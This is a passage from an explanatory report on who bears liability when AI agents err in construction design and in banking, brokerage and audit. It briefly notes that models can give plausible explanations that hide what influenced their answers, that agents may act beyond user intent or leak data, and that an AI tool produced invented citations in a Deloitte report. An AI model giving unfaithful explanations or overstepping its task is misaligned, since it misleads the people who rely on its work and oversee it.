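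A design-builder may owe the owner a result, while its architect owes it only reasonable care. If a careful architect and a good agent both miss a design conflict, this mismatch between contracts can leave the design-builder to cover the whole loss.

### Responsible charge

US engineers also have duties under licensing law, which apply whatever their contracts say. An engineer may put a professional seal on a document only if they were in responsible charge of the work. NCEES's *Model Law* (2023), a template from the council of US licensing boards for engineers and surveyors, defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision". Samsami cites a fuller definition from the 2025 edition, which includes being able to answer questions about the decisions made.

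Several states already apply such a test. In North Carolina, an engineer must have the authority to change or reject work in progress as well as the final product, personally know the project's needs and limitations, and be able to answer questions about engineering decisions in enough detail to show proficiency (North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, 2024). The Nebraska Administrative Code uses almost the same words. The California Code of Regulations requires engineers to show that they made a decision, or reviewed and approved it, and knew enough about the project to do so, but they don't have to defend the decision as they would against an opponent in court. They may be asked about methods of analysis, the choice of materials or the economics of alternatives.

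Suppose an agent chose the galvanised brackets and the structural engineer sealed the drawings after checking that they looked complete. A licensing board asks why galvanised steel was suitable for a damp wall cavity. If the engineer can say only that the agent selected it, the board could find that the engineer was not in responsible charge and issue a reprimand or a fine, or suspend the engineer's licence. It could do this even though no rule mentions AI, and even if the brackets never rust. In a negligence claim, the same answer would make it harder for the engineer to show reasonable care.

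Asking the agent for an explanation does not solve this problem, because models can write a plausible reason that leaves out what influenced their answer. The engineer needs reasons that do not depend on the agent, such as how damp the cavity will be, how long the wall has to last and what the relevant standard requires.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) holds that an engineer in responsible charge must be involved from conception to completion, and that reviewing documents afterwards without that involvement is not enough. An engineer who gives a general assistant a whole design job and sees only the result would have trouble meeting that standard. With bounded agents, the engineer can review the work between tasks, for example by checking the loads before another agent sizes the beams. A firm could get the same benefit by having a general assistant stop for approval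 at those points.

### What the professional bodies say about AI

NCEES added a position on AI to its policies in August 2025 (NCEES, *Licensure Exchange*, 2025). It makes licensed professionals ultimately responsible for decisions, tells them to check AI outputs independently, and calls for clear records of methods, data sources and assumptions. The position has no legal force until a state adopts it. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) gives the state's licensees the full text but notes that Idaho has not adopted it in law or rules.

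In *Policy Statement 573* (2024), the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) similarly says that AI cannot be held accountable and cannot replace the judgement of a licensed engineer. Breaking a professional society's policy is not in itself an offence, but an expert witness could cite the policy as evidence of what competent engineers do. In a later article, ASCE (2025) warns that overreliance on AI may tempt engineers to take on work beyond their competence.

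State boards differ in how much they ask of engineers who use AI. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI software as a tool that its rules do not directly ban. The North Carolina board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) go much further. Under them, engineers must be able to reproduce an AI program's output without AI, should give it only data that a licensee has verified, and should keep records of inputs, outputs and checks.

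An engineer could meet the reproduction test for a single beam by sizing it again with ordinary structural software. The test is harder to apply to an agent that compares thousands of possible frames. The engineer could verify that the chosen frame is safe, but might not be able to repeat the search that found it. The guidelines do not specify whether verification would be enough in that case.

These rules apply to the licensed engineer, not to the company that made the agent. NSPE wants people who develop or deploy AI that directly affects public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. This is only the society's position for now, but if states adopted it, a vendor's staff might have professional duties of their own.

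Surveyors have a more specific standard from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), whose members include the quantity surveyors who measure and price building work. Sensors and Systems' *RICS releases first global standard for responsible use of AI in surveying* (2025) gives its start date as 9 March 2026. Samsami notes that the standard is mandatory for members and regulated firms and requires them to keep a register of AI risks. Where AI has a material effect on their work, surveyors must also tell clients in writing beforehand and record why they consider an output reliable.

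For a quantity take-off, a surveyor could meet the last requirement by remeasuring a sample of the doors and walls and recording the differences. If the client later disputed the total, this record would be much more useful than a general statement that someone had reviewed the agent's work.

### Five agents on one bridge

The previous section gave the EU AI Act classifications of the five agents in Samsami's platform, which belongs to a hypothetical contractor repairing a highway bridge. The reasons for those classifications, and the US rules that also apply, show how much the law can vary within a single project.

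Samsami concludes that the agent that assesses the bridge is outside the EU AI Act's high-risk class, even after the 2026 amendment, although a wrong rating could contribute to a collapse. The Act's list of critical infrastructure covers safety components used to manage and operate digital infrastructure, road traffic and certain utilities. It does not mention bridges or other structures, and it does not cover design or inspection.

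Somji reads the Act more broadly and expects some uses that affect safety or infrastructure resilience to count as high-risk. Samsami follows the wording of the list more closely. But whether the agent counts as high-risk could change with its permissions. If it could close a lane when it detected damage, a regulator might see it as a safety component in the operation of road traffic.

The agent that assigns workers is high-risk because the Act covers systems that allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits, or that evaluate their performance. Some systems on the Act's list can be exempt, but not if they profile individuals. Samsami treats crew allocation and subcontractor scoring as clearly covered. That may be too broad, since an agent might fall outside the rule if it assigned crews only by trade and availability, or scored companies without assessing individuals.

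The safety agent raises another problem if it infers that a machine operator is tired. The Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and Samsami considers it unresolved whether detecting fatigue falls within that exception. Breaching the ban can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

US federal standards for bridge inspection require a qualified team leader to be at the bridge and take an active part throughout. Samsami found no mention of AI or drones in the regulation. An agent may therefore help assess photographs, but it cannot replace the team leader.

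Licensing rules may soon be clearer about this work as well. NCEES (2026) proposed a motion for its 2026 annual meeting that would explicitly include assessing the condition of structures in engineering practice. A task force argued that these assessments, unlike routine inspections, require a high degree of engineering judgement, and that many states' definitions of engineering practice do not explicitly mention them. If a state adopted the wording, a firm would find it hard to present an agent's condition rating as mere data processing.

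Samsami's five positions combine EU and US law, so a real bridge is unlikely to be subject to exactly this set. A European bridge would come under national inspection rules instead of the US ones. Wherever the bridge is, the contractor should repeat the classification when the vendor adds a function to an agent.

### What the standard contracts leave out

Bracewell (2026), another law firm, reports that the AIA's standard contracts have no provisions on liability for AI or autonomous equipment. Frantz Ward adds that the contracts do not specify how much human review AI-generated work needs, or how to divide responsibility between the project team and a software provider. In Britain, where most building projects use JCT or NEC forms, Somji makes a similar criticism of standard construction contracts in general.

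Someone is still liable for the loss over the brackets despite this silence, because the existing duties still apply. The silence causes more trouble when an agent finds a problem and nobody acts on it. Loring (2026), writing for ConsensusDocs, a US publisher of standard construction contracts, considers a contractor whose AI system flags a possible defect that its staff then overlook. The owner could argue that the contractor had reason to know about the defect, which would weaken the contractor's Spearin defence. Yet an alert on the contractor's dashboard would probably not count as the written notice of a claim that the ConsensusDocs 200 contract requires.

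If the contractor's agent had flagged the brackets, the alert could count as a warning to the contractor but not as notice to the owner, so the contractor could lose on both points. Loring says that courts increasingly see AI as a "silent witness" but cites no case, so it is unclear how much weight an unread alert would carry. A contractor could reasonably reply that its agent produced hundreds of false alarms. That reply would be stronger if the contractor had a written procedure for who reviewed alerts and how quickly, and a record of why staff dismissed each one.

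Bracewell recommends adding clauses that require each party to disclose its AI tools, keep their logs and have a person review any output before it determines a safety, design or payment decision. It also advises negotiating caps on vendor liability that reflect the possible loss on the project, not a small multiple of the subscription fee. An owner can obtain the clauses more easily than a higher cap because it can require them in its tender documents.

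### Professional indemnity insurance

Architects and engineers usually rely on professional indemnity insurance, which US insurers call professional liability insurance, to pay claims for negligent work. If the architect negligently missed the bracket conflict, an ordinary policy might cover the owner's loss, up to its limit and after the deductible. Such policies usually exclude liability for promises that go beyond reasonable care, including fitness for purpose. If nobody was negligent, a design-builder could therefore owe the whole $840,000 under such a promise and have no insurance to cover it.

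AI makes the cover less certain. Frantz Ward points out that insurers designed these policies around human error. Loring warns that professional liability policies may not pay for mistakes based on an AI's recommendations, especially if the vendor marketed the AI as reducing the need for professional judgement. Cyber insurance may not help if the loss came from a wrong answer rather than a data breach. According to Somji, insurers may ask firms to disclose their use of AI, impose conditions or exclude some uses.

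Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability cover by adding standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage, so a design firm has to check its professional policy separately for a similar exclusion.

Professional indemnity policies normally cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the firm did the work, so a new exclusion can affect past projects. Suppose the architect used the agent in 2026, its insurer added an AI exclusion in 2027, and the owner claimed in 2028. The 2028 policy would apply, so the exclusion could remove cover for work that was insured when the architect did it. Before renewing a policy, a firm should ask how any new exclusion treats past projects.

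Insurance also affects what a claim against a vendor is worth. Browne Jacobson warns that AI developers are often start-ups without enough assets or insurance to pay a large claim. Bracewell advises project teams to require vendors to carry substantial insurance for technology errors.

### Who owns the interfaces

A project can assign bounded agents along its existing division of work. The architect could use one agent for the specification, the structural engineer another for the structural drawings, and the subcontractor a third for its submittals. Each firm would select and supervise its own agent, and the firm's existing contract would cover the result.

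Neither of those packages covers the bracket conflict. The architect's agent could write a correct specification and the engineer's agent a structurally sound drawing without either agent checking one against the other. Samsami recommends giving every interface between agents its own owner, and compares this to the practice of appointing a coordinator when several parties work on one site.

That owner should usually be a licensed professional. NCEES's *Model Law* counts design coordination as engineering work, and the Construction Specifications Institute (CSI, 2024) quotes model wording that includes coordinating technical documents prepared by others. An orchestrator can pass files between agents and report mismatches, but a person has to decide which document is right. For the brackets, the contract could make the structural engineer responsible for choosing the material and the architect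 responsible for confirming that the specification, drawings and submittal match.

If one general assistant read all the documents, there would be no interface between agents, and the assistant would have a chance to notice the conflict. But the structural engineer would still have to be in charge of the structural decisions, and the architect of the architectural ones. A single session that mixed both kinds of decision would need a record of who had directed and approved each one.

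If the owner supplied the same assistant to every firm, responsibility for an error would be even harder to assign. The architect could argue that the owner chose the tool, and the owner could reply that the architect was still responsible for the design. Frantz Ward expects the party that selected a faulty tool to be held responsible, and suggests sharing liability when the parties chose it together. The firms would do better to settle this in their contracts before anyone uses the assistant.

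Whoever is responsible for an interface also needs enough paid time to check it. Suppose the architect's fee covers a coordination review every two weeks, but agents let the engineer and subcontractor reissue their documents every day. The subcontractor could order the wrong brackets before the architect next compares the documents. The contract would need to either fund more frequent reviews or prohibit ordering materials until the architect has approved the latest versions.

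## Who answers for an error in finance

In most countries, a bank, broker or insurer may outsource work to another company but still answers to its financial supervisor for that work. In the US, the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* states that a bank's use of third parties "does not diminish its responsibility" to operate safely and obey the law. The same applies if the third party gives the work to an AI agent.

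This rule determines who answers to the supervisor. Whether a customer gets compensation depends instead on contracts, negligence law and the rules on how firms must treat customers.

### One wrong debt figure

Suppose a data vendor uses a bounded agent to read company filings and record each company's total debt. One company's annual report shows debt of $300 million, but the agent misses a later filing that discloses another loan of $150 million.

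A large US bank buys the data. Its credit model divides the company's debt by its yearly earnings of $100 million and gets 3.0 instead of the correct 4.5. The model therefore estimates a 2% chance that the company will default within five years, when the right ratio would have produced an estimate of 6%. The bank's brokerage arm recommends bonds to cautious clients only if this estimate is below 3%, so the company's bond passes. A general assistant drafts the recommendation, an adviser sends it, and a retired client invests $200,000. The company later struggles to repay its loans, the bond's price falls by 30%, and the client loses $60,000.

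The client would claim against the brokerage, because its adviser made the recommendation. US brokers need a reasonable basis for what they recommend, so the client could argue that a careful firm would have compared the vendor's figure with the latest filing. The brokerage could reply that it had reasonably relied on an established vendor. If the client won, the brokerage could try to recover the money from the vendor, but the vendor's contract would probably limit the claim.

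Tracing the mistake to the vendor's agent would not change whom the client can sue. The loss could be much larger, since a bank uses the same figure many times. If 500 clients had each bought $200,000 of the bond, they would have lost $30 million in total.

### What the new US model-risk guidance leaves out

US banks used to manage risks like this under SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on models. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers statistical models and conventional machine learning, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, and the agencies will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but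 they can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The exclusion divides the chain in the example into pieces that come under different rules.

| Step | Main US rules or guidance in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The vendor's agent reads the filings | Third-party guidance |
| The debt figure enters the bank's model | Model-risk guidance, which covers vendor data and the quality of inputs |
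| The model estimates the chance of default | Model-risk guidance |
| A program applies the 3% limit | General risk management, because the model-risk guidance excludes simple fixed rules |
| The general assistant drafts the recommendation | General risk management and the broker's duty to supervise |
| The adviser sends it | Rules on how brokers treat clients |

The bank therefore has a reason to test the agent's figures even though the guidance does not cover the agent itself. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell says that generative and agentic AI remain subject to banks' ordinary risk management and governance, and that the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use such systems. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the agencies have left bankers to sort out the problems of agentic AI themselves.

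The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. Following a recent executive order, the OCC (2026) uses "super intelligence" for everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence. The framework advises examiners to consider what could go wrong and how much a system can do without a person, rather than how sophisticated it is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. In the example, the adviser's approval limits what the general assistant can do, while the vendor's much narrower agent affects every recommendation that uses its figure.

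The framework sets no requirements for banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state supervisors, who oversee about 79% of US banks, has also published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Some state officials want binding law. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

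### How a bank validates a model

Validation means checking whether a model works well enough for its intended use, normally before anyone relies on it. The Federal Reserve divides it into three parts.

Validators first examine the model's design, including its assumptions and the data behind it. For the credit model, they would ask why debt divided by earnings should predict default, and whether the ratio means the same thing for an airline as for a software company. They then compare the model's estimates with what happened. Of 1,000 companies with an estimated default risk of 2%, about 20 should default, so 50 defaults would suggest the model understates the risk. Staff keep monitoring the model after the bank starts using it, in case its performance changes. The people who challenge the model need enough expertise, independence and standing in the bank to get it changed.

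All of this starts from a clear statement of the model's purpose, which is easy to write for a bounded agent. The vendor's agent has to record the total debt of listed companies from their filings. A validator can draw 300 companies at random, work out the right figures by hand and compare them with the agent's. If the agent gets all 300 right, its error rate is probably below 1%, because an agent that was wrong 1% of the time would pass this test only about 5% of the time. The sample also has to include enough companies with later filings, or the test will reveal little about the mistake in the example.

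A general assistant that staff use for 20 jobs would need 20 such tests, or 6,000 cases, for the same assurance about each. Nobody could prepare a test for a use that employees haven't thought of yet. The model-risk guidance warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds risk and may need further analysis, yet people buy general assistants partly for unplanned work.

A bank can reduce this difference by approving the assistant for a short list of uses and blocking the rest. Limiting use makes validation practical, and a general model can work within such a limit. The OCC's framework takes a similar approach. According to the summary in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may record what an agent is and is not designed to do, who can start it, what data it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person must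 step in.

Even a well-defined agent may not stay validated for long. If the vendor changes the underlying model, the 300 correct answers came from a system that no longer exists. Morrison Foerster notes that the framework allows for this, suggesting that banks adapt their checks to systems whose answers vary or that another company continually updates.

### Why sound parts can make an unsound whole

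A bank could validate every agent and model in a process and still get wrong results from the combination. Suppose a company has $300 million of loans and $150 million of lease obligations. Under the vendor's specification, the agent excludes leases from debt, so it correctly reports $300 million. But the bank built its credit model on data that counted leases as debt. The agent and the model would each pass their own tests, yet the model again calculates a ratio of 3.0 instead of 4.5.

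The mismatch over leases is an integration failure. It would affect every company with large leases, however accurate the components were, so their error rates would not predict it.

To find an error, the bank has to test the whole process. It could take companies whose debts it has already checked, run their original filings through the vendor's agent, the credit model and the assistant, and compare the final recommendations with those it expects. It should repeat the test when any component changes. A general assistant that did the whole job would need the same test.

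The current US documents differ on this point. The Federal Reserve recommends assessing the risk of conventional models both individually and in aggregate, including how models depend on one another and on shared data. The OCC framework lists interdependencies among the factors a bank might consider for AI, but says it does not imply any requirement to aggregate AI risk. A bank that followed only the OCC framework might miss the lease problem, since none of its systems is faulty alone.

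### Vendors in the US and the EU

In September 2026, the US banking agencies proposed a replacement for their 2023 guidance on third-party vendors. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that comments are open until 16 December and that the agencies plan to withdraw the 2023 version once the new one is final.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), banks would remain liable for what their providers do when carrying out regulated banking activities. But the proposal would give banks more freedom in choosing and supervising vendors. A bank could accept a newer technology company that cannot share some requested information, if other factors made up for that. It could also choose not to keep extensive records of low-risk vendors,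 and examiners would consider its "reasonable judgment" about which relationships carry the most risk.

That flexibility could be a problem with AI agents. A vendor that supplies one debt figure may look low-risk even though that figure affects hundreds of recommendations. A bank would do better to rate the vendor by where its output is used than by the size of the contract.

EU financial firms work under stricter rules set by the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a binding regulation that has applied since January 2025. DORA makes a firm fully responsible for its obligations even when it relies on a technology provider, and gives the firm's management body ultimate responsibility for technology risk. Firms must keep a register of their technology contracts. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm rights to inspect and audit the provider.

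These terms would help a European bank trace the debt figure, because the bank could demand access that many other customers of AI vendors lack. DORA also requires providers to help when a technology incident affects their service. But it focuses on failures such as outages, cyberattacks and corrupted data, so an agent that runs normally but misses a filing may not count as an incident. DORA does not specify how the bank and the vendor share the client's $60,000 loss.

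### Naming a responsible manager

Britain goes further by holding individuals responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can act against the manager personally, but it has to show that the manager failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken.

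The best illustration involves ordinary software. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many lost access to their accounts. An affiliated company, SABIS, ran the platform and relied on many subcontractors. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed the outsourcing properly. Among other failings, he had not obtained enough assurance that SABIS was ready.

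A manager responsible for the bond recommendations could similarly be asked whether anyone tested the vendor's figures against later filings, and who knew that the vendor left out leases. If one manager is responsible for the data agent and another for the credit model, the bank also needs to name someone responsible for the connection between them.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers, said in 2025 that it would rely on existing rules, including the senior managers regime, and did not plan AI-specific ones. In January 2026 it launched a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail financial services. That month Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the regulators' approach as too passive. It asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how much assurance senior managers should have about AI systems before being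 held responsible for harm those systems cause. The existing rules make clear who is responsible, but they give managers little guidance on how much testing is enough, such as whether 300 test cases would suffice.

### Brokers and Singapore's new guidelines

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, discussed the risks of agents in its annual report for the first time in December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Deschamps Marquis, in *FINRA's 2026 report addresses emerging trends and current practices*, lists the risks that agents may act beyond what the user intended or disclose sensitive data, and says FINRA encourages firms to develop supervision specifically for agents. FINRA also warns that general-purpose agents may lack the knowledge for complex industry tasks, a weakness that a bounded agent built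 on the same model could share.

FINRA's report creates no new rules, as GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI* points out, but it indicates what examiners will look for. A broker's existing duty to supervise its business applies to the assistant that drafted the bond recommendation.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued guidelines written for AI on 7 October 2026, covering all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The parts on oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle in October 2028. The regulator had proposed a single transition period of 12 months, according to Linklaters' *Singapore*. The guidelines cover agentic AI, which the US model-risk guidance excludes. However, a Singapore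 bank that used the faulty debt figure today would be judged under older rules.

### What an external auditor must do

A listed bank also has an external auditor, who gives an opinion on whether its financial statements are fairly presented. If the bank owns some of the same bonds and uses the credit model to value them, it remains responsible for its accounts even after the auditor gives an opinion. The auditor is responsible for the quality of the audit.

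In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. The partner in charge must supervise the work, and the audit file must let an experienced auditor with no connection to the job understand what the team did, what evidence it found and what it concluded. The file must also identify who did the work, who reviewed it and when. An AI agent cannot serve as the person who did the work or the person who reviewed it, so a person must take responsibility for anything it produces.

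In July 2024, PCAOB staff published a summary of their discussions with audit firms about generative AI. Firms told them that employees who used the tools remained responsible for the results, and that supervisors should review such work as carefully as any other. That review could take up much of the time the tools save, since even the best models in FinancialAuditBench left errors in many workpapers.

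Britain's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in audit in June 2025. The guidance includes advice on how to document AI tools and an example of a tool that selects unusual accounting entries for testing. An accompanying review found that the six largest firms did not formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality. The firms could therefore show that they had approved a tool, but had less evidence on whether it improved their audits.

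Bounded agents fit audit files well because audit teams already divide their work into separate procedures, each with a preparer and a reviewer. But if an auditor's agent checks the bank's debt figure against the database of the same vendor that supplied it, the two will match even if the figure is wrong, so the auditor still has to open the company's filings, including the later filing.

### Deloitte's refund in Australia

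The best-documented case of a professional firm paying for AI errors comes from consulting. Deloitte Australia received about A$440,000 from the Australian government to review the system that automates penalties for jobseekers. After the government published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

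Deloitte corrected the report in October and disclosed that it had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The government said the report's findings and recommendations had not changed.

Deloitte repaid part of its fee because it had delivered the report under its own name, even though the department had licensed the tool and ran it in its own Microsoft account. There is no public sign that OpenAI or Microsoft, which hosted the model, contributed to the repayment. The government spent staff time dealing with the errors.

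The case is only an analogy for finance. Deloitte was working as a consultant, so the rules on audits and financial advice did not apply. No investor lost money by relying on the report. The refund was an agreed price reduction, and no court decided who was liable. In the bond example, refunding the adviser's fee would cover very little of the client's $60,000 loss. The errors in the Deloitte report were also easy to prove once someone looked for the references, whereas a client who received a plausible default estimate would have no such obvious sign that it was wrong.

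### Enforcement so far

No financial regulator appears to have announced an enforcement action in 2026 over a wrong answer from an AI agent. Most earlier US cases that mention AI concern false advertising. In 2024, for instance, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI.

Two cases from 2025 come closer. The SEC fined the investment firm Two Sigma $90 million because it had known for years that employees could make unauthorised changes to its trading models and had not fixed the problem. Two Sigma also repaid $165 million to funds and accounts that had lost out. Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, which it accused of failing to test its automated lending model for unfair results. Both cases concerned a firm's failure to check or fix its systems, though neither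 involved an agent built on a language model. A bank that knew about the lease mismatch and kept using the debt figures would be in a similar position to Two Sigma.

The lack of public cases is weak evidence of how often agents make mistakes in finance. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that US bank examiners now ask about AI in routine examinations. Examiners usually keep their findings confidential, so they could require a bank to fix a faulty agent without the public hearing about it. Public cases also take time. Two Sigma had identified the weakness in its models by 2019, almost six years before the SEC fined it.
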